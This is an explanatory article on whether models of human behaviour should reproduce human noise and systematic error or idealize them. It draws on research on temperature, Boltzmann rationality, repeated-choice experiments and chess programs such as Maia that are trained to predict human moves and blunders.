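# When an AI system should reproduce human variability and error rather than idealize it

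## The difference between copying people and improving on them

A human model gives the probability of each thing a person might do in a given situation. Psychologists, economists and engineers build these models to forecast behaviour, simulate it and work out what people want. People make mistakes, and the same person may choose differently when a situation recurs, so anyone building a human model has to decide whether to reproduce the mistakes and variation or remove them.

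In a given chess position, players of a certain level might choose the best move 50% of the time, a natural-looking mistake 30% of the time and some other move 20% of the time. A program with these figures still has to play a move, and its designer can choose among three targets.

### Three targets for one choice

The program can sample, drawing its move at random according to the three percentages. Over many such positions, it then makes the players' mistakes as often as they do. It can instead always play the top choice, the move to which the model gives the highest probability. Or the designer can have it play the move that is best by a standard that does not depend on what the players do.

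Sampling from accurate probabilities gives a faithful model, which is a human model meant to match what people do, including their errors and variability. Using the outside standard gives an idealized model, which shows what people would do with some or all of their errors removed. Always taking the top choice is harder to classify because it keeps only people's most common action, and whether that removes error depends on the position. With the figures above, the most common move is also the best one. If the first two figures were swapped, so that half the players made the natural-looking mistake and 30% found the best move, a top-choice program would make the mistake every time, twice as often as the players.

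Where the majority is right, always playing the top choice makes a program much stronger than sampling does. Over ten positions like the original one, a sampling program finds the best move five times on average and finds all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, while a top-choice program finds all ten every time. *Transcendence* (2024) describes play close to the top choice as an implicit majority vote over the people in the training data, which is how a program can become stronger than everyone it copies.

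The outside standard needs a definition too. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) defined it exactly for part of chess by counting a move as an error if it worsens the result the player could have forced, for instance by turning a certain win into a draw. Tables called tablebases list that result for every position with up to six pieces. On a fuller board the standard has to come from a chess engine, which beats any human but is not guaranteed to be right. It may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. Anderson and colleagues also mention a softer standard, which treats it as an error to choose, from two drawing moves, the one that sets the opponent fewer problems. The best move then depends on how people play, so even a designer who wants to improve on people may need a faithful model of them.

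### Noise and systematic error

Two very different groups of players could produce the 50-30-20 split. In one, the players are all alike, and each finds the best move half the time. In the other, half of the players always find it and 30% always make the natural-looking mistake.

Noise is variation in one person's choices when the same situation recurs. A systematic error is a mistake that recurs in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If players choose a move in the same position on eleven separate days, the most common choice of a player from the first group will usually be the best move, while a player from the second group who always errs will make the same mistake every time.

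*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A model that treats each day as a separate, slightly noisy attempt at the best route still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to policies, which are rules for how the person acts in every situation. Four days of route A raise the probability that this person's policy is to take A, which changes the prediction for the fifth day.

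### Where the probabilities come from

One way to build a model of human behavior is imitation learning, which trains a model on records of what people did until its output approaches their choices. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) built the Maia chess models this way from online games. The designer needs no theory of why people err, because the data already contains their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that imitation learning requires a large amount of data from the setting in question, and that what the model learns there may not carry over to another.

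The other way starts from what the person wants. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the person. In chess, this might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the planner as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and places all of a person's rationality and bias inside it. A perfect planner plays straight from the tablebase, while a beginner's planner might look one move ahead and take any piece it can.

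In these terms, idealizing a person means keeping their reward function and replacing their planner. To do this, the designer has to know which parts of the person's behaviour come from the reward function and which come from the planner, and may not be able to tell from behaviour alone.

### Temperature

Sampling and the top choice are two points on one scale. Designers move along it with a setting called temperature, written T, which changes the model's probability p(a) for each action a as follows:

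p_T(a) is proportional to p(a)^(1/T)

The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so the results sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, and the program plays the three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

| Temperature | Best move | Natural-looking mistake | Something else |
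|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software usually handles a setting of 0 by picking the top choice, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run.

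The table treats "something else" as a single move. Suppose it is instead four moves at 5% each. At T = 0.5, the best move then has a probability of 71.4%, the natural-looking mistake 25.7%, and the four rare moves 2.9% combined. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates rare moves but leaves a common mistake largely in place. If the mistake is the most common move, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent.

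Language models, which build text by choosing one small piece at a time, use the same formula. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that only sampling from the unaltered probabilities reproduces the model exactly. If a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, a program that always writes it uses it too often.

### Noisy rationality

Temperature reshapes probabilities that a model already has. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, produces probabilities from the values of the options. It is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with errors that grow rarer as they grow costlier:

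P(a) is proportional to exp(β × value of a)

Suppose one move is worth 1 and another 0. At β = 1 the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the person picks the better move 73% of the time. At β = 3 the weights are 20.1 and 1, so the person picks it 95% of the time. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the rationality constant and gives its two extremes: at β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit the choices approach perfection.

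The error rate depends only on β multiplied by the gap in value between the options. A person with β = 1 also errs just 5% of the time when that gap is three times as large. β is also called "inverse temperature" because applying a temperature T to noisily rational choices has the same effect as replacing β with β/T, so halving the temperature doubles β.

*LESS is More* (2020) traces the rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In his theory, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, this gives the formula above. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, report that the rule is used across psychology, economics and AI, and derive it another way. They assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available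 reward. They then take the probability distribution that adds the least information beyond that assumption, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes an oddity of the rule, called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on offer. If we add a second worthless move to the example at β = 1, the probability of the better move falls from 73% to 58%, even if the new move is a near-copy of the old bad one. Extensions of Luce's model try to avoid this by grouping similar options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points to random-utility models, in which the person adds a random error to the value of each option and then picks the option with the highest total. When the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, these models give exactly the formula above.

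Systematic error is a more serious problem. If, in the earlier chess position, the best move wins, the natural-looking mistake loses, and every other move draws, then noisy rationality with any β above zero makes each drawing move more likely than the losing one. But the players choose the losing move 30% of the time and all the drawing moves together 20%, which no value of β can reproduce. The designer could replace the true values of the moves with the players' own estimates, but would then need to know how the players misjudge the position, which noisy rationality was supposed to make unnecessary.

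### Five uses of a human model

Designers use models of people for five main purposes: predicting what people will do, standing in for them in tests, working or playing with them, learning what they want, and acting on their behalf. A model's mistakes have different consequences for each purpose, so a target that suits one may fail for another.

The best way to predict what people will do depends partly on how the forecast is scored. Someone who must name a single move in the chess position does best to pick the most likely one, which is right 50% of the time. A guess sampled from the player's move probabilities is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). But the most likely move can't be used to estimate how often players go wrong here, because it puts the figure at zero. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model for this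 use a forward model, and say it should be both accurate and able to generalize to new settings. Theories of human choice have tended to sacrifice one for the other.

When an AI system stands in for a person in a test, its errors affect the results. Companies test customer-service agents on simulated customers, which are also language models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which volunteered all the relevant information and never expressed real frustration. Simulation can also make agents look worse. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out required information or gave wrong information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of people. Asking models to imitate people helps only in part. *Noise, Adaptation,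 and Strategy* (2025) gave language models 30 rounds of human decisions about the minimum price to set in an auction and had them continue, but the models' choices still varied less than people's.

The idea of a machine that imitates people by erring on purpose is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that a machine posing as a person would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator" who set it arithmetic problems. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

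A program that works or plays with people can use a model of human behavior to predict the other person's next move or to choose its own. A chess program might need to expect natural-looking mistakes from a human teammate without ever making them itself, but an opponent that never makes them may be no fun to play. People also adapt to the systems around them, as Ho and Griffiths stress, so a record of how they behaved before the program was introduced may be a poor guide to how they will behave with it.

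Reward inference means working out what a person wants, in the form of a reward function, from their behaviour. The human model is used here to separate what the person wants from their mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common case, developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach as noisy rationality with one fixed β for all the feedback. This allows for occasional mistakes, but a mistake that people repeat looks like a preference. A system that observed the commuter for four days could infer that route A has some advantage, which might be true.

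A system that chooses on a person's behalf often also has to predict what that person will do next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that, for prediction, a robot could model someone as switching between habit and noisily rational choice, with a β for each individual. For the system's own choices, Armstrong and Mindermann note that designers often prefer learning a reward function to imitating behaviour when the system must outperform people or work in new environments. But an outside standard can differ from what the person wants. A chess player who enjoys wild positions may knowingly pass up the best move, and a program that plays it for them overrides a deliberate choice.

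## How much of human variability is random

When a person's choices vary in ways a model doesn't predict, the cause may be chance or some detail of the situation that the model leaves out. To separate the two, researchers give someone the same choice twice, usually without saying so, and count how often the answer changes.

### Counting reversals

Suppose a person picks the worse of two options with probability p. If chance alone decides, the two answers are independent. They differ when the person picks the worse option and then the better one, or the reverse, so the reversal rate is:

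p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a person errs independently with probability p = 0.3 each time they answer a question, their answers to the same question asked twice will differ 42% of the time. If they instead err always and only when the better option is on the left, their error rate could still be 30%, but they would give the same answer each time the question was repeated with the options in the same positions, so the reversal rate would be 0%.

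A rate in between indicates a mixture. At 21%, half of the variance in the person's choices comes from chance and half from differences between situations. This would happen, for instance, if the person erred at random 30% of the time in half of the situations and gave the same answer every time each of the others was repeated.

The formula needs a separate value of p for each kind of situation. Someone who errs by pure chance on 10% of easy choices and 50% of hard ones has an average error rate of 30%. Their reversal rates are 18% and 50%, which average 34%. An analyst who put the average error rate into the formula would expect 42%, and might mistake the shortfall for a hidden pattern in the errors when it comes only from the difference in difficulty. Pooling people with different error rates causes the same problem.

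### The slot-machine experiment

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, applied this method to 65 students who played games with two simulated slot machines, one of which had a higher average payout. In each game, the researchers dictated the first four plays to control what the students knew about each machine. The students then chose freely, either once or six times. Trying the less familiar machine could improve later choices only in the games with six free choices.

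Each student played about 65 games twice, several minutes apart, with the same instructed plays and payouts. Wang and Wilson looked only at the first free choice and calculated how often students would reverse it by chance alone, separately for each payout difference and amount of information. In both short and long games, students reversed some choices, but fewer than chance alone would produce.

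To estimate the size of each part, they fitted a model in which a student compares the machines by adding up several terms:

advantage of right machine = difference in average payout + A × difference in information + b + fixed term + random term

The student chooses the right-hand machine if the total is positive. A is a bonus for the machine the student knows less about, and b is a preference for one side. The fixed term, which Wang and Wilson call "deterministic noise", is the same in both versions of a game, while the random term is new each time. The fixed term accounted for 14.25% of the two terms' combined variance (95% interval 4.9% to 28.8%), and the random term accounted for the other 86% or so.

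Wang and Wilson regard 14% as a lower bound on the fixed share and 86% as an upper bound on the random share. Their model counts any difference between the two versions of a game as random, even if it has a definite cause, such as where the student was looking or what they remembered from earlier games. The fitting method also underestimated the fixed term by about 32% when the researchers tested it on simulated students with known amounts of each kind of variation, though it recovered the random term almost exactly. Still, 14% is an estimate, and the interval around it includes smaller shares. The percentages also cover only the variation that the rest of the model doesn't explain. They exclude a student's steady preference for the right-hand machine, for example, which is predictable but falls under b.

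Both terms grew by about the same proportion when the students had six choices ahead. This would happen if payouts influenced their choices less. The choice depends only on the sign of the total, so halving the weight on payouts has the same effect as doubling every other term. In noisy rationality, halving that weight corresponds to halving β.

### Where the noise arises

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of noise within a person. Sensory noise affects what the person perceives. Computational noise arises while the person works out the answer. Response noise enters after the decision, for example when a finger hits the wrong key.

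Sensory noise can explain little of the variability in choices between gambles, because people can read the prizes and probabilities. In the studies that Sanborn and colleagues review, people reversed about 25% of their choices between gambles with similar expected values when asked again. Chance alone would produce this rate if people picked the gamble they liked less 15% of the time. Some of the reversals could come from a gradual shift in taste, but one analysis allowed for people becoming more cautious over time and still found that more than 14% of repeated choices were inconsistent.

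Reversals are much rarer when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any prize level and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 dominates a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Two studies of such choices found reversal rates of 2.39% and 5.48%. People are as likely to select the wrong option by accident on these questions as on others, so such accidents can explain only a small part of the 25%. One computational explanation is that a person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. This can change whether they choose a safe gamble or a risky one, but anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the dominant gamble whatever their attitude to risk.

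Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that noise arises while people work out what options are worth. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) scanned 33 people as they chose among lotteries, and measured how badly each choice conflicted with the person's other choices. Greater conflict went with more activity in regions that also tracked the value of the chosen lottery, but not in the primary visual area. This correlation does not prove that activity in those regions caused the inconsistency.

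*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) separated all three kinds of noise in one task. Participants watched a rapid sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, and judged which of two or three decks they came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped, so a single card was weak evidence. The ideal method is to work out how strongly each card supports each deck, add up the support, and choose the deck with the highest total.

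Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about 90% of the variability to the inference itself, meaning how people interpreted the cards and combined them. Response noise affects only the final answer, so it should be the same after 2 cards as after 16, but the participants' deviations from the ideal grew steadily with the number of cards. Sensory noise would also grow, but it was too small to explain the errors. It would have had to be so large that people could reliably tell tilts apart only if they differed by about 20 degrees, and in tests with single cards people needed a difference of only about 2.4 degrees.

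They then repeated sequences without telling the participants, none of whom reported noticing. Fixed biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards and to tilts near the vertical or horizontal, accounted for 33% of the deviation from the ideal with two decks and 37% with three. The remaining deviation, about two thirds, was random.

These fixed shares are more than twice the 14% in the slot-machine experiment, but Drugowitsch and colleagues counted every deviation from the ideal, while Wang and Wilson counted only what their model left unexplained. The biases that Drugowitsch and colleagues could identify made up 72% of the fixed part with two decks and 46% with three. When those biases are excluded, the fixed share of the remaining deviations is about 12% with two decks and 24% with three. The share of human variability that counts as random therefore depends on what the model already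 explains.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) points out that a person may deviate from the ideal even when using the right method, because they carry it out imprecisely. The paper recommends testing every combination of good or bad method with precise or imprecise execution.

### Heavy tails and persistent errors

Models often imitate human error by adding independent Gaussian noise, which draws a new error from the same bell curve for every answer, but human errors have a different pattern. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe, participants tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but some were far larger than expected from a bell curve, a pattern called heavy tails. Changes that would have been three standard deviations below the average on a bell curve were about five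 below it. A change that extreme occurs about once in 3.5 million cases under a bell curve, while these data imply about once in 740.

The errors were also autocorrelated, meaning that each one depended on those before it. Their pattern was close to "1/f noise", in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so a person may press too late for a long stretch and then too early for another. Large changes tended to follow other large changes. In other experiments, people's repeated estimates of a probability varied most when the average estimate was near 50% and least near the ends of the scale, whereas the usual Gaussian model gives every answer the same spread.

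A simulated person with independent Gaussian noise can have the right average and overall spread, yet almost never make an extreme error or perform badly for half an hour. Its errors also cancel out too easily. The average of 100 independent errors is typically a tenth the size of a single error, but the average shrinks more slowly when errors persist from one answer to the next. This matters for any method that averages one person's repeated answers to remove noise. Most of the evidence on the shape of human noise comes from estimates and response times, since choices between two options give little information about it.

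Slow drift in a person's judgment can also distort reversal counts, because the person's answers to a repeated choice will agree more often when the repeats are close together. Drugowitsch and colleagues compared close repeats with distant ones and found no significant difference in the split between fixed and random variation.

### Whether noise does useful work

Sanborn and colleagues argue that computational noise is part of how people think, though they accept that noise does harm when someone is driving or climbing stairs, and that top surgeons and athletes earn more partly because they are less variable. If noise instead comes from unreliable neurons, less of it should always be better.

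Occasional random choices may help people explore. A person who always takes the option that looks best may never discover that another is better. Consistent with this, Wang and Wilson's students became more variable when they had more time to use what they learned. But they also sometimes chose the machine with the lower average when they had only one choice left, even after seeing both machines equally often. Those choices were poor bets, because the students had no later choices in which to use what they learned.

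Sanborn and colleagues propose another benefit. The world is too complicated for anyone to calculate the probability of every explanation, so they suggest that the brain draws samples instead, much like a statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts with one hypothesis, such as that an animal in a picture is a cheetah, and compares it with a similar one, such as that the animal is a leopard. A more likely hypothesis always replaces the old one, and one that is half as likely replaces it half the time. Over many steps, the process visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability.

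Each step starts from the last, so successive answers resemble each other, as human answers do. A more elaborate version runs several searches at once, some moving more freely than others, and occasionally swaps their positions, which also produces the rare large jumps. In a task where people predicted prices, this version fitted most participants better than models without sampling. Researchers have not yet applied it to tasks such as the card experiment and still need to extend it to preferences.

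Even if sampling is a good way to think, a single choice based on it can be bad. If someone's evidence makes option A 70% likely to be better than option B and they act on one sample, they choose B 30% of the time. If they follow the majority of three independent samples, they still choose B about 22% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples under time pressure, which would make their choices less predictable.

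### Randomizing on purpose

People may also vary their choices deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between lotteries. In one question, the first lottery gave a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and the second gave equal chances of 16 and 94. The researchers paid for only one of these choices, picked at random, so the students had no reason to vary their answers to spread their risk.

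When repeats of a question were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. When the researchers told them that each question would appear three times in a row, 71% still did. At least once, 29% paid a five-cent token to have a computer flip a coin for them. Most of those who changed their answer across the three consecutive repeats said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, often to hedge. Someone unsure how much risk to accept might reason that a mixture of a safe and a risky lottery will not be too bad either way.

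The students switched almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. At least 39% switched on each of these when the repeats were far apart, including two questions where the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens. On a question where one lottery dominated the other by an average of half a token, at most 6% switched. Noisy rationality based on expected value gives the opposite result, because it makes errors rarer as the difference in expected value grows.

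Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate. This assumes that a person's mood and estimates stay the same when a question immediately repeats, and they acknowledge that their test would not be decisive otherwise. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), adds that the students thought for a long time about the first of three consecutive questions and hardly at all about the other two, as if carrying out a plan. It also cites a study of German university applicants who had to submit several rankings at the same time, only one of which would count. Of these applicants, 14% submitted inconsistent rankings without any strategic reason.

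Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomize, but argue that this does not explain ordinary inconsistency. They found that the original experiment had no questions of intermediate difficulty, so it was hard to separate the effect of a hard question from that of two lotteries being almost equally attractive. Their own experiment used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate how each person valued risk, and another 37 to test the estimates. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference. When the same people could choose an exact mixture of two lotteries, their mixtures did not match how often they had picked each one in repeated choices. In another experiment, where a coin flip cost money, participants took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

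*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) takes a position between these two. The study repeated the original design with new lotteries and 109 participants. When repeats were scattered and unannounced, people switched on 34% of easy pairs and 38% of hard ones. When repeats came in a row, the rates fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and much of the remaining switching to deliberate choice. But if computational noise is new on every attempt, some of the remaining switching is noise too. The evidence supports deliberate randomizing as one cause of variability, but it does not establish how much of the variability it explains.

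Randomizing on purpose can also be a mistake. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice 20 times at once and found that a sizable group mixed their answers in every kind of task, even when one option dominated. Mixing in proportion to the odds lowers accuracy, as it does when guessing chess moves. If a colour comes up 70% of the time, someone who bets on it 70% of the time wins 58% of bets, compared with 70% for someone who always bets on it.

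### Using the split to design a model

A designer can hope to predict the fixed part of human variability. A model of the card task improves if it accounts for the order of the cards, because people overweight recent ones. Repeating some situations shows how much more the model could improve. If people reverse their choices almost as often as they would by chance alone, more detail about the situation will improve the model little.

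A model can match the random part of human variability only as a distribution, by sampling. If a person errs at random 30% of the time, even the best single guess will be wrong for 30% of their answers, which limits any prediction score. To imitate that person over a whole session, the model should also reproduce any runs of errors. Some of what looks random may be predictable from other data. If errors persist, a person's last few answers help predict the next one, and hesitation or eye movements might too.

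The designer of an idealized model has to decide which variation is error. Agranov and Ortoleva describe three explanations for inconsistent choices. If a person's preferences change, each choice may be right when they make it. If their preferences are stable and they make mistakes, the designer should look for the stable preference. If they want to randomize, a model that always picks their most frequent choice removes something they wanted. All three can make people switch equally often, so the designer needs other evidence, such as whether people still switch when they know a question is being repeated, or whether they will pay for a coin flip.

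## Chess programs trained to repeat human mistakes

Human decisions are often hard to grade, because an observer may not know what the person wanted or which option was best. Researchers can grade every chess move more easily, because players normally want to win and engines have been stronger than any human since about 2005. They also have plenty of data. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the free site Lichess publishes its games with the moves, clock times and players' ratings. A player's rating rises when they win and falls when they lose, and someone rated 200 points above their opponent should win about 75% of the time.

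Most positions occur only once, so a model has to generalize from similar positions rather than count what people did in each one. Researchers usually score it by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its top choice is the move the human played. Accuracy alone can mislead, since even a perfect engine will match many human moves because people often play well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who built the Maia models with two colleagues, also required that a model of players at one level predict those players better than it predicts others.

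### Why weakening a strong engine fails

Chess sites have long offered beatable opponents by weakening a strong engine, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. To test whether this makes an engine play more like a human, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They tried to predict the moves with 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15.

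These versions matched 33% to 41% of the human moves. Every version was most accurate on the strongest players, whereas the shallowest versions should have predicted the weakest players best if shallow search resembled weak human play. The deepest version was the most accurate overall, although it plays far better than the people it was predicting. But accuracy did not rise steadily with strength, because depth 1 did better than depth 5.

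CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, compares the weakened engine's play to regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in. A likely reason is that a shallow search misses anything beyond its limit, even dangers an experienced player would recognize at a glance. It also rarely misses a simple capture within that limit, though beginners often do.

The researchers also tested Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, and weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training. The best version matched 46% of human moves, but no version was especially good at predicting moves at one particular skill level. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

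### How Maia works

Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built it in four steps:

1. They sorted Lichess games into the nine rating bands, keeping only games in which both players belonged to the same band. They left out the fastest games, and all moves after either player had less than 30 seconds left.
2. They gathered 12 million games for each band and trained a separate network on each set.
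3. For each position, the network received the board and the last six moves by each player, and produced a probability for every possible move. Training then adjusted the network to make the move the human had played more likely.
4. To predict a move, they took the network's top choice without any search.

The adjustment in the third step minimizes a penalty called log loss, which for each position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the move actually played. Suppose players split 50%, 30% and 20% among three moves. A model with these probabilities has an average penalty of 1.03. A model that overestimates the probability of the most common move, with 80%, 10% and 10%, has an average penalty of 1.26. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often people play each move, so this kind of training favors a model that reproduces human play, including mistakes.

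The table shows the rating band in which selected programs were most accurate.

| Program | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

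Each Maia model was most accurate at or near the level it was trained on. The lowest accuracy of any Maia model in these bands was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equaled the highest accuracy of any engine.

When a player makes a serious mistake such as giving away the queen, Maia's top prediction is that same move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab. The group argues that this could not happen if weaker players played good moves with random blunders mixed in, because random blunders are unpredictable. Many errors must therefore be common to players of a given level, though this does not show that any one player would repeat the mistake.

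Adding tree search made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Tree search explores likely moves and replies, then favours the moves that lead to good positions. Even 10 steps of exploration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further steps made no difference. One would expect this if people often play the move that looks natural, because search steers the program away from such moves when they turn out badly.

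### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player is about to blunder, but not which move they will play. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. To estimate that chance, they took Stockfish's evaluation of the position and looked up how often Lichess players had won from positions with the same evaluation.

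The test set contained 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board. Adding the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was right 63.0% of the time with the same information.

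Blunders are less common in real games than in this test. If 5% of moves were blunders and the network were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. The network could still help rank positions by how dangerous they are.

Group behavior was easier to predict, perhaps because grouping the decisions averages out some of the noise. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the researchers predicted whether more than 10% of the players who faced them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. These positions came almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games, where exact repeats are common.

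The researchers also tried using the move-predicting models to forecast blunders, but the specialized networks did much better. A model that predicts people's moves well is therefore not necessarily the best at predicting when they will blunder.

### One model for all levels

Because the Maia models are trained separately, their predictions can change erratically from one rating level to the next. One model might find the right move in a position, the next might miss it, and the one after that might find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position.

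In 27% of sampled positions, Maia-2 gave the correct move a higher probability at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia models. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. Maia-2's accuracy in predicting human moves averaged 53.25% across three broad skill groups, almost two percentage points above the best single Maia model. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of this gain to the new design and the rest to more training data.

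*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3. The model uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and processes the 64 squares of the board as separate units. It correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves on a test set where Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Allie, an earlier model that treats a game as a sequence of moves, predicted 55.7% on the same test without search and 55.9% with it.

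Maia-3 improved on earlier models mostly in predicting strong players' moves. At low and intermediate levels, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players' moves follow simple patterns but vary too much to predict any better, while strong players are more consistent but choose moves for reasons that are harder to model. They infer this from how accuracy changes with rating and model size. Giving the same players the same positions again would test it more directly.

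Part of the apparent randomness in human moves can come from information the model lacks. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven board positions as well as the current one, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. Earlier positions can reveal a player's plans and habits, even though the rules of chess make nearly all of this history irrelevant to the best move.

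In August 2026, *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) went further by adding the clock. The model receives the last 20 moves, the time control and the time left, and scores 55.23% on a test balanced across 11 rating bands. A version that saw only the board and the ratings scored 47.61%. Adding the move history raised this by 5.24 points, and adding the clock information raised it by another 2.38. The clock information improved the score by at least two points in every band.

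Kumar S concludes that ignoring history is the main weakness of models that use only the current position. But Maia-2 also ignores history, and its published score is more than five points higher than that of Otter's position-only version. Some of Otter's gain from adding history may therefore make up for a weaker starting point. Kumar S took Maia-2's score from its paper and did not run the model on Otter's test set, so Otter's two-point lead over Maia-2 is only a rough estimate. Otter's score is not directly comparable with Maia-3's either.

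Otter predicts too few blunders, which Kumar S describes as a limitation of all such models. Part of the shortfall comes from counting only the move the model rates most likely, which leaves out less common mistakes even when the model's probabilities are right. Move-matching accuracy therefore can't show whether a model's probabilities for rare mistakes are correct.

### When search helps

Search seems to become useful for predicting the moves of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with the Stockfish engine. Maia-3 first lists its 16 most likely moves, which almost always include the one the human played, and Stockfish searches and scores only those. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities, having learned from human games how much weight to give the scores.

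On blitz games, which last a few minutes, this raised accuracy for players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%. The benefit shrank quickly at lower ratings:

| Player's rating | Reduction in log loss compared with Maia-3 |
|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% |
| Above 3000 | 18.5% |

Matilda had also trained on more games by elite players than Maia-3, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with engine scores and one without. The version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. For players above 3000, adding them reduced log loss by a further 9.6%.

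The original Maia result and this one are consistent with a simple explanation. Average players often choose a move because it looks right, so a program that calculates further plays differently from them. The strongest players calculate well enough to reject many attractive mistakes, so a model needs some calculation to predict which ones they will reject.

But the two experiments used search differently. In Maia, search directly changed the choice of move, while Matilda learned how much weight to give the search results. Carlson gave Matilda no engine scores for players rated below 2500, so the study did not test whether this use of search would help with average players. Allie's small gain from search also suggests that the harm depends on the method.

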